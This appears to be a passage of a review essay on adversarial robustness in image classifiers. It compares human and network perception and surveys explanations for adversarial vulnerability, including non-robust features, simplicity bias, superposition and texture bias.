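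*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports later experiments in which agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between participants and images. Much of it looked like educated guessing from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled the choice of images and answers. Zhou and Firestone themselves think their participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously. They also doubt that people could decipher the faint perturbations, spread over a whole photograph, that most robustness research uses, and suggest that the limits of the eye may be the reason. Their results therefore show that people can find a resemblance when prompted, but not that the images fool them.

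### Perturbations from robust networks

These experiments don't rule out small changes that strongly affect people but that ordinary networks are poor at finding. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) tested this possibility by computing perturbations with adversarially trained networks. Perturbations from these robust networks strongly disrupted what people saw, almost as much as they disrupted the robust networks themselves, while perturbations in the same small range from ordinary networks left it highly stable. The robust networks' perturbations could also steer people towards a class chosen in advance. The "wormholes" of the title are short routes from an image of one class to a nearby image that people place in a very different class.

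One plausible reason is that an ordinary network responds to patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool it without changing the features people use. Adversarial training removes much of that response, which forces the attacker to change features that both people and the network use. Whatever the explanation, the result weakens the claim that people are robust to every small perturbation, because part of their apparent robustness came from the choice of network used to attack them.

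*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines neurons in IT, the late visual area for recognising objects. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that adversarial attacks affect primate neurons. If individual neurons are no more stable than the units of a robust network, a person's stable judgement may depend on how the brain combines the responses of many neurons. Copying the responses of single neurons could then add little robustness beyond what adversarial training already provides.

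### Present levels, and how high they can go

Robust accuracy on ImageNet is well below the roughly 75% that Bunzel reports for the best CIFAR-10 model, even though the perturbations allowed are usually half as large. Reznik and colleagues list 21 robust ImageNet classifiers, most of them from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard in February 2025. On a sample of 1,000 images, the classifiers' robust accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 62.3%, and their accuracy on the clean versions ranged from 69.6% to 79.7%.

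Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more computing power could raise the CIFAR-10 figure. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted a formula to the resulting loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, leaving a loss of E. B and E depend on how realistic the artificial images are. E was 0.56 for images from one of the better generators, and the formula gives 0.48 for images that match real ones perfectly.

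The formula indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on, and a network less than a third of its size then beat it, with 71.59% robust accuracy against 70.69%. A bigger run reached 73.71%, a record at the time. But the formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate of human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. The bigger run used a little over 10^21, so this prediction extrapolates to about a billion times more computation. It also assumes the same training method and type of network throughout, and a better prior would change the curve.

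To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test images, out of 10,000, that their best network misclassified. Three members of the team classified these images and were right on about 64% on average. If we assume they would also have been right on every image the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

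Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters recognised the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, because the perturbation had made the image look like another class. In such small images, many faint changes can together make one animal look like another. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

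These numbers come from three raters, all members of the research team. Some of the images were also hard before the attack. The network's clean accuracy is 93.68%, so it misclassified about 630 of the 2,629 without any perturbation. The raters did clearly worse on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so the attack destroyed information that people use. Still, 90.46% is not a robust accuracy for people, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because the attack targeted the network. The match with the predicted plateau could also be partly a coincidence. In practice, 100% is the wrong target for CIFAR-10 at this budget, but the gap between about 75% and about 90% is a real shortfall.

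### Images on which robust networks disagree

Reznik and colleagues tested whether networks with high robust accuracy have learned to divide images into classes as people do. They used controversial stimuli, which are images made so that two networks confidently give different answers. They tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, two of them convolutional networks and two transformers.

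To make an image, Reznik and colleagues picked two of the networks and assigned each a different class, for example "lion" to one and "race car" to the other. An image generator trained on ImageNet turned a list of numbers into a picture. A search algorithm tried 22 lists at a time, scored each picture by how strongly both networks favoured their assigned classes, and moved towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. The generator produces object-like pictures, so the results were not just noise. The researchers kept three pictures for each combination of two networks and two classes, which gave 1,008 images.

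Sixty people then classified 168 images each, with no time limit. For each image, they chose between the two assigned classes and stated how certain they were. Every image received ten judgements. The table shows how well networks and other people predicted an individual participant's choices.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement with participants (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Made to divide it from another network | 48.6 to 51.3 |
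| Majority of the other participants | The same images | 85.0 to 86.8 |
| Each of the four networks | Made with the other three networks | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 67.3 on average |
| One other participant | All 1,008 | 81.3 on average |

The experiment's design accounts for much of why the scores are near 50%. For each image, two of the four networks gave opposite answers, and participants had to choose one of those answers, so every response agreed with exactly one of the two networks. If people agreed with one network 60% of the time, they agreed with the other 40%. The two scores therefore average 50% whatever people choose. The average across all four networks is also 50%, because each network was used for the same number of images.

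The design allowed individual networks to score above or below 50%. A network that shared people's class boundaries would have scored far above 50%, and its opponents would have scored below it. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who followed one network's preferences, with a realistic amount of variation, and that network scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real data, none of the four networks scored much higher than the others. This was true even for judgements that participants called certain, where the networks' agreement ranged from 48.0% to 52.6%.

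The search also puts the targeted networks at a disadvantage in the comparison with people. It selected images to which one network gives a confident answer and another gives a contradictory one, so it concentrated on mistakes specific to each network. Nobody ran such a search against a human participant. If someone could find the images on which one person disagrees with everyone else, that person might also look very unusual.

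The 17 further networks are a fairer test because Reznik and colleagues did not use them to make or choose any image, and left out close relatives of the networks they did use. These networks agreed with a participant on 67.3% of images, while two participants agreed on 81.3%. The gap of 14 points (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0) can't be the result of making or choosing images to fool these networks. Both figures measure agreement between single observers, whereas a comparison with a majority averages out individual quirks.

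The images still came from disagreements between robust networks and probably include many that are hard for such networks in general, so the 67.3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. The test also included only networks with adversarial training, so it can't show whether that training makes networks more or less like people. In earlier work on small images, cited by Reznik and colleagues, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. Among the 17 networks, higher robust accuracy was not associated with higher agreement, although a sample of that size could miss a moderate relationship. Adversarial training only controls a network's answers on images close to natural ones, and the test images were not that close.

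### Large changes that leave the answer intact

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack. The algorithm starts with a photograph that the network classifies correctly and changes it to make the network more confident in the right answer, while keeping the total change above a minimum size instead of below a maximum. On CIFAR-10, the largest changes were about as big as the image content. They turned the photographs into coloured noise, but the network still gave the original label every time, with nearly full confidence.

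In a pilot with five people, accuracy fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at the largest adversarial perturbation, where they answered "cannot tell" in 83% of only 12 judgements. The network had no "cannot tell" option, but its confidence shows that it was not guessing. Random noise of the same total size reduced human accuracy to 5%, and the pilot was too small to show whether the two conditions differ.

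Other networks had trouble with these images too. With the largest changes on CIFAR-10, a second convolutional network recognised 48.5% of them. On ImageNet photographs, where the changes could be larger still, a second network's accuracy fell to zero. A small vision transformer, a type of network that usually relies more on shape, did worse on the images than the second convolutional network. The images therefore produce different responses in the attacked network than in other observers in general, including people, much as the controversial stimuli did.

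Adversarial training did not help. A network trained this way, with 45% robust accuracy on ordinary attacks, kept its original label on every one of the most heavily altered images. It was trained to ignore small changes, but the training did not require it to detect when the object was gone.

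## Why networks use image features that people ignore

Networks respond to image patterns that people don't notice, and they can still classify an image confidently after everything people rely on has been removed. Researchers have attributed this to how networks add up their inputs, the photographs they learn from, the kinds of rules training finds most easily, and the range of images a network assigns to a class. These explanations suggest different priors, so the choice of prior depends on which are right.

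### Many small effects add up

At first, researchers suspected that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks are too linear. As in the CIFAR-10 arithmetic above, changes that an attacker chooses add up in a weighted sum, while random ones mostly cancel. An attacker who changes every input by ε can shift the score by

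shift = ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 inputs, weights of ±0.01 and a budget of 4/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by about 23.6. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically shifts it by about 0.06. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of about 388, compared with 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

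Deep networks are not linear, but many of their units come close. The common ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, which makes training easier. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear functions to work on deep networks as well. Their fast gradient sign method needs only one step, unlike the attack in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. It moves every pixel value by the full budget at once, in the direction that increases the loss:

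δ = ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the image)

This is the strongest possible attack on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, and it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is large, but people can still read the digits easily.

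The linear account also explains why training with random noise offers little protection. Random noise hardly changes the network's score, so the network learns little from it. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise of the same size as the attack to the training images, the deeper network still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

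A shift of 23.6 may not be enough to change the network's answer, because the score of an unaltered image is also a sum of 150,528 terms. Suppose each pixel value in a photograph differs from neutral grey by 0.1 of the brightness range, in the direction that supports the right answer. The score is then about 151, and a shift of 23.6 can't change its sign. With equal weights, the attack succeeds only if pixel values support the right answer by less than ε on average. The linear account therefore explains how an attacker exploits faint evidence, but not why a network relies on it.

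Networks are also probably not linear enough for the linear account to hold. If they were, a single step would be the best attack, but Salvatore and colleagues point out that attacks made of many small steps work better. Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents an algorithm that finds every point on a line through image space where the slope of a network's response changes. They applied it near test images and rejected a basic assumption of the linear account for several networks. Networks trained with DiffAI, a defence against attacks, were much more linear than others, although Goodfellow and colleagues had expected nonlinearity to help against attacks.

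Tanay and Griffin (2016) propose instead, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, that the boundary between two classes tilts towards the data. The boundary can then lie very close to natural images in directions along which those images hardly vary.

### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on faint evidence because it is good evidence. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

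average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

average of [ min over δ in S of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose that photographs of cats contained faint stripes, 2 brightness levels strong, and photographs of dogs contained the same stripes with light and dark swapped. The stripes would identify the animal perfectly, but an attacker who could change each pixel by up to 8 levels could swap them without visibly changing the animal. Ordinary training doesn't discourage the network from using the stripes, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the label.

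To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and picked a new class, such as "cat". They computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary trained network classify the dog as a cat, and saved the perturbed image with the label "cat". To a person, this is a mislabelled photograph of a dog. They did the same for the whole training set, trained a new network on the perturbed images and their new labels, and tested it on the original, correctly labelled test images. The table gives the new network's accuracy in percent. Restricted ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

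| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, new class determined by the old one | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network could not have learned the right labels from the visible animals, so it must have learned them from the perturbations. The perturbations therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class.

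A perturbation towards "cat" might add traces of visible cat features. In a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues, Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could produce only a small amount of accuracy. The last row of the table is stronger evidence that the network learned from the faint patterns. In that experiment, all images of one class received the same new label, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call ordinary dogs cats and get almost everything wrong. The actual network was right 43.7% of the time, so the faint patterns often outweighed the visible ones.

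A second experiment removed the non-robust features instead. For each training image, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image and altered it until the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network responded to both in the same way. The altered images had the features that the robust network uses, but the rest of their content was unrelated to the label. A new network trained normally on these images had good accuracy on the original test images and kept much of it under attack. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the training data, though the robustness here came from the adversarially trained network used to make that data.

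Non-robust features would also explain why perturbations transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images and tested them on the normal test set. Perturbations computed against the original network more often fooled normally trained networks of the architectures that scored higher on this test.

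Their mathematical analysis shows why a good classifier would use such features. In it, two classes each form a bell-shaped cloud of points. Suppose the class averages are +1 and −1 in one direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and +0.1 and −0.1 in another, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The first direction alone gives the right answer 84% of the time, and the second gives it almost always. The most accurate classifier gives the second direction 250 times as much weight, yet a change of 0.2 along it turns one class average into the other. This is a direction of low variance, as in Tanay and Griffin's account. Ilyas and colleagues describe vulnerability as a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance, one set by how much the attacker may change the image and the other by how much the data vary. They describe adversarial training as a prior that makes the classifier's measure more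 like the attacker's.

Critics have mostly questioned how far these results extend. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others and can't be used to train a good classifier, so some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many non-robust features may be familiar to people, because they respond to small parts of recognisable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, reasoning that if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The fall in accuracy from 95.3% to 63.3%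 on CIFAR-10 also suggests that non-robust features contain less information than whole images, at least in the form that perturbations can add to an image.

### A preference for rules that are easy to learn

Usefulness can't be the only reason, because networks also ignore useful features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one piece is enough. If positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

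Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples made of 50 numbers: one simple, single-cut feature and 49 complex, five-band features. Each feature alone was enough to predict the label perfectly. After training, the researchers shuffled the values of the 49 complex features between examples, and the networks' answers stayed the same. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks to guessing. The result was the same with 249 complex features. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

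Networks behaved the same way on images that combined a handwritten digit and a vehicle. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Four standard convolutional networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue.

A network that uses only one feature is fragile because an attacker only has to change that feature. If the network used all the features, the attacker would have to change many of them, so its margin (the distance from an example to the nearest point where the answer changes) would grow with the square root of their number. In Shah and colleagues' tests, over 99% of the adversarial perturbation went into the simple feature. Adversarial training increased the margin somewhat by getting the network to combine several simple features, but the network still ignored all the complex ones.

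The preference for simplicity still helps networks classify new images. A large network can fit even random labels, so some of the rules that fit its training data depend on accidents in particular images. Simple rules can depend on fewer such accidents, so they tend to work on new images from the same source. But a rule is robust only if small changes to an image don't make it fail. A rule that applies a threshold to one feature can classify almost every image correctly, even if a small change to any image would move it across the threshold.

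Relying on simple features can limit even ordinary accuracy. When Shah and colleagues made the simple feature only 95% predictive, networks still used it alone and reached about 95% accuracy, although they could have reached 100% by using the complex features.

The effect of the preference also depends on what counts as simple. Colour and texture are probably simple for a network, because small filters can detect them anywhere in an image, whereas recognising a cow's outline requires combining many edges. Shah and colleagues suggest this distinction, but their claim that misleading features in real photographs are simple remains a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note that such experiments rely on partly artificial images because the field has no general definition of a feature (*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, 2023). They define the bias rigorously, but only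 for networks with one hidden layer.

People also have strong learning preferences, but different ones from networks. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) taught people and networks to sort artificial figures into five classes. Each figure consisted of 30 to 55 coloured patches arranged in five bars. Both the figure's shape, defined by the arrangement of the bars, and a second feature predicted the class. Depending on the experiment, the second feature was the colour and position of one patch, the colour of one bar, the average patch size or the overall colour. Each group of 25 people practised on 300 figures, seeing each for one second and getting feedback after every answer. Test figures with only one of the two features then showed which one they had learned.

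People learned the shape and ignored the patch, the bar colour and the patch size. When test figures had no coherent shape, they scored 20% to 24%, which is no better than chance. They ignored these features even when the features predicted the class every time and shape predicted it for only 80% of training figures. The network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, favoured the non-shape feature when it was as predictive as shape, and relied on it almost exclusively when it was more predictive. An ideal learner with no preferences would have learned both. The exception for people was overall colour, which about half of them used instead of shape, and almost nobody used both.

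People struggled to learn some predictive features even when there was no shape to learn, so a preference for shape does not fully explain why they ignore them. With only one predictive feature available, their accuracy was 98.7% for overall colour, 52.4% for patch size, 21.5% for the colour of a bar and 17.5% for a single patch. The network learned all four. Malhotra and colleagues then told new participants what to look for, showed each figure for three seconds and offered more money, but they still performed at chance on the bar and the patch. A pilot study showed that people could see and remember the position of a patch, so poor eyesight was not the reason.

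Malhotra and colleagues think limited memory keeps people from learning the bar colours. A person would have to remember five colours per figure and compare them across many figures. A feature that a network learns easily can therefore be too hard for a person to learn, and part of the human prior may be a limit on what people can learn.

The comparison is imperfect because adults have had a lifetime of experience with objects whose shape matters, while the network trained repeatedly on 2,000 figures. To make up for this difference, Malhotra and colleagues also tested a network that had first trained on images designed to teach it to use shape. This network still switched to the more predictive feature, even when only its last layer could change. The experiments did not include distorted or attacked images, so they can't show that the human preferences make human vision robust.

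### Regions that fill almost all of image space

Salvatore and colleagues consider all the images that a network would accept as members of a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class:

PM(c) = all images x for which p(c | x) > 0.9

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the network assigns to class c, and pixel values range from 0 to 1. To sample the set, Salvatore and colleagues start with random noise and change it step by step to raise the probability of a class such as "cat" until it passes 90%. They repeat this up to a million times.

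They then measure how many dimensions the samples occupy, mainly with the participation ratio:

d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' positions along them are uncorrelated. If three directions have a variance of 1 and the rest have none, the ratio is 9/3 = 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

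For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. The images CLIP accepted for a string of random letters had as many dimensions as those it accepted for "a photo of a bedroom", and both sets looked like noise. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that almost any image lies close to the region of almost any class, so a small perturbation can move it there.

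Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the participation ratio tended to fall as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a ratio of about 250, still far above 10. The fall came mostly at high robust accuracy. One network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had ratios of 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and its samples looked like noise. Samples were recognisable only for a few classes with low ratios, such as horse, dog and deer in a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, where the ratios were 140, 133 and 80.

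To explain why the number of dimensions should matter, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with a simple shape, an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. In each direction, the squared difference between two random points is 1/6 on average. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so each of these contributes the full 1/6. In the other d directions, only the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts.

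With D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of about 510 for a 10-dimensional ellipsoid. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 in the full-dimensional case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so doesn't account for a random point lying furthest outside the ellipsoid along its short axes.

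Distances in the trained networks also fall as the number of dimensions rises, from about 600 for the regions with the fewest dimensions to nearly zero for those with the most. The formula gives at most 512. The measured distances are higher partly because the search stops at an accepted image that may not be the nearest one, and probably also because accepted images tend to have extreme pixel values. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can cover a squared distance of at most about 3, far less than even the simulated value of 50. The ellipsoid therefore explains why more dimensions should shorten the distance, but it doesn't show that they shorten it enough for an attack.

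A bigger problem with the comparison is that the human and network figures come from different kinds of sample. Salvatore and colleagues measured the human side from photographs, not from every image that people would accept as a cat. People also accept cats in drawings, in odd colours and under visible noise, and they accept a photograph with a faint pattern added in any of the 3,072 directions. Faint patterns barely change the participation ratio because they have little variance, but stronger noise would raise it. The figure of 10 dimensions is therefore probably too low for human perception, by an unknown amount. The network's figure would also be about 10 if researchers measured it from photographs the network classifies correctly. It is still clear that ordinary networks confidently accept huge numbers of noise images that nobody would call a cat.

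Two features of the method also affect the comparison between networks. The search starts from noise that varies in all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples keep nearly all that variation, so a short distance and a high participation ratio are partly the same finding. The fixed threshold of 90% confidence is also stricter for robust networks, which are usually only 60% to 70% confident on test images they classify correctly. Ordinary networks often exceed 95% on such images.

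Finally, the evidence from trained networks is correlational. None of the networks was trained specifically to have fewer dimensions, and adversarial training could lower the participation ratio and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms. A more direct test would be to reduce the dimensions without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

### Features that share directions

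*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) attributes the problem to how the network represents features internally. A layer with 20 units has only 20 fully independent directions, but it can represent many more features if it lets them overlap. This overlap, called superposition, works well as long as few features are active at once, because each one then disturbs the others only slightly and the network can learn to suppress small disturbances.

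An attacker can make the disturbances add up. Suppose a "cat" feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 unrelated features. Activating one of them by 0.1 adds only 0.005 to "cat", but activating all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. The linear account adds up small changes to pixels in the same way, but here the changes are to hidden features, and the attacker can repeat the process at every layer. This would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features involved share only their overlap with the target.

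Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. When features were active less often, the networks packed in more of them and became more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one comparison, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features also seems to matter.

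The evidence from real image networks is weaker because nobody can count their features directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features at a time. These worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a common image network, which suggests that those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis know of no other explanation, but the autoencoders might also work better if the activity of robust networks varied in fewer directions. Gorton and Lewis also could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

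Gorton and Lewis use superposition to interpret the mislabelled dogs differently. They suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are useful in themselves, so a new network can learn from them even if the photographs contain no faint cat pattern. They did not repeat the experiment to test this interpretation.

### Which explanations are compatible

A faint perturbation can change a network's answer because small effects add up across pixels or overlapping features. Non-robust features in photographs supply some of the weak evidence that adds up this way. Training settles on them even when more robust features are available, perhaps because it favors rules that are easy to learn. The resulting network could well accept a vast range of images that mean nothing to people.

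The explanations differ on how many features a network uses. In Ilyas and colleagues' framework, a network learns any feature that predicts the label. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks failed to use features that were more predictive than the one they relied on. Both can be right about photographs if most non-robust features are also simple, but checking this would require a measure of simplicity that works on real images. A larger network should suffer less from superposition because it has more room for its features, but it would not help if the cause is predictive patterns in the photographs, since it would learn those too.

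Salvatore and colleagues also doubt that non-robust features fully explain the lack of robustness, because the region of images that a robust network accepts has fewer dimensions throughout. If the network merely ignored a pattern, it would accept images with any amount of that pattern, and the region would stay just as wide in that direction.

What a prior could achieve depends on which explanation is right. If non-robust features contain information found nowhere else in the image, a prior that removes them will lower accuracy on clean images, as adversarial training usually does. If networks use them only because they are easier to learn than equally predictive features, a prior could remove them without lowering accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial dataset that fits the second case, on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate. Training with the usual loss finds a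 fragile one, while adversarial training finds one that is also robust.

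## A prior for shape over texture

Noise, snow and blur damage an object's fine surface detail more than its outline, and people can recognise line drawings that have no surface texture. A network that relied more on shape than texture might therefore classify distorted images more accurately. To test this, researchers need a way to measure which cue a network uses and a way to change which one it uses.

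### Images with conflicting cues

In ordinary photographs, shape and texture indicate the same class. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two by showing convolutional networks (CNNs) cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. A standard network classified one such image, a cat with the skin of an elephant, as an Indian elephant with 63.9% confidence.

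They began with 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin or a mass of bottles. Four standard networks classified all of these correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then combined the pictures in pairs. It passes both through a trained network and adjusts a new image step by step. The new image has to match the object picture in the responses of the network's later layers, and the texture picture in a set of averages:

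G_ij = average over positions p of F_i(p) × F_j(p)

F_i(p) is the response of filter i at position p, so G_ij is high when filters i and j tend to respond strongly at the same places. Because G_ij is an average over positions, it contains no information about where those places are. Matching these averages therefore copies a texture without its layout.

Ten people and the four networks sorted 1,280 such images into the usual 16 classes. After dropping the images whose shape and texture came from the same class, Geirhos and colleagues calculated the shape bias:

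shape bias = S / (S + T)

Shape bias is S/(S + T), where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T is the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, although the instructions didn't mention either cue. The networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Other participants still had a substantial shape bias when the experimenters told them to ignore the shape and name the texture.

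### Answers that match neither cue

The formula leaves out every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports shape and texture answers separately, so we can calculate how many answers were left out. The table shows three of the paper's ResNet-50 networks. The first three columns of numbers are percentages of all the cue-conflict images.

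| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Neither | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 13.5 | 48.2 | 38.3 | 21.9 |
| Detecting how far an image is rotated | 14.2 | 29.8 | 56.0 | 32.3 |
| Labels, with strongly altered images | 38.3 | 23.3 | 38.4 | 62.2 |

The second network first learned to detect rotation, and then only its final part learned the object classes. Its shape bias is 10.4 points higher than the first network's, almost entirely because it gave fewer texture answers. Its share of shape answers is only 0.7 points higher, and more than half of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

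*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme hypothetical case. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 80%, the same as one that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%. Difficult images account for some of the answers that match neither, since Geirhos and colleagues noted that both people and networks found many of the images hard to recognise. Even so, a rise in shape bias is evidence of better shape recognition only if the number of shape answers also rises.

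### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, to make texture useless as a cue. They used a different style-transfer algorithm from the one that made the test images, so that a network couldn't do well just by getting used to it. A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised photographs had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%.

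This network was also more accurate than an ordinary one on every distortion except blur from the 2018 comparison with people. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that a shape-based representation makes a network robust, and suggested that it also explains human robustness.

Their results on the standard set of 15 corruptions are less clear. The table shows the average corruption error (lower is better) and the accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

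| Training images | Corruption error | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| Stylised photographs | 77.3 | 60.2 |
| Both | 69.3 | 74.6 |

Training on stylised images alone reduced the error for noise but raised it for blur, changes in brightness and JPEG compression, so the average error barely changed. The average fell only with training on both stylised and ordinary images. The network trained on stylised images alone was also less accurate on clean images, which may hide some benefit, but these results don't show that relying more on shape makes a network more robust.

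Stylised training is also not a simple prior in the sense used here, because its content depends on tens of thousands of paintings, even though it makes no reference to the test distortions.

### Where the preference for texture comes from

Convolutional networks can learn shape. Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, with either the large or the small letter as the correct answer. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so the preference for texture must come mostly from something in ordinary ImageNet training.

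One cause of texture bias is random cropping. During training, the network usually sees a randomly chosen part of each photograph, which can be as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop often cuts through an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. When Hermann and colleagues used a fixed central crop instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and shape bias also rose in three other architectures. Random cropping is used because it improves accuracy, which fell from 76.6% to 70.7% without it.

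Altering the appearance of the training images had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues added color distortion, blur, and noise, used larger crops, applied the alterations more often, and trained for longer. Together these changes raised the shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2%, without any stylized images.

The training objective mattered less. Among ResNet-50 networks that learned without labels, shape bias ranged from 14.4% to 37.0%, with the highest value from SimCLR, which trains a network to produce similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. A network trained with ordinary labels on images altered in the same way reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain SimCLR's result better than its objective does.

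Changing the architecture had no consistent effect on shape bias. Replacing convolution with attention in one network lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%, all well below 50%.

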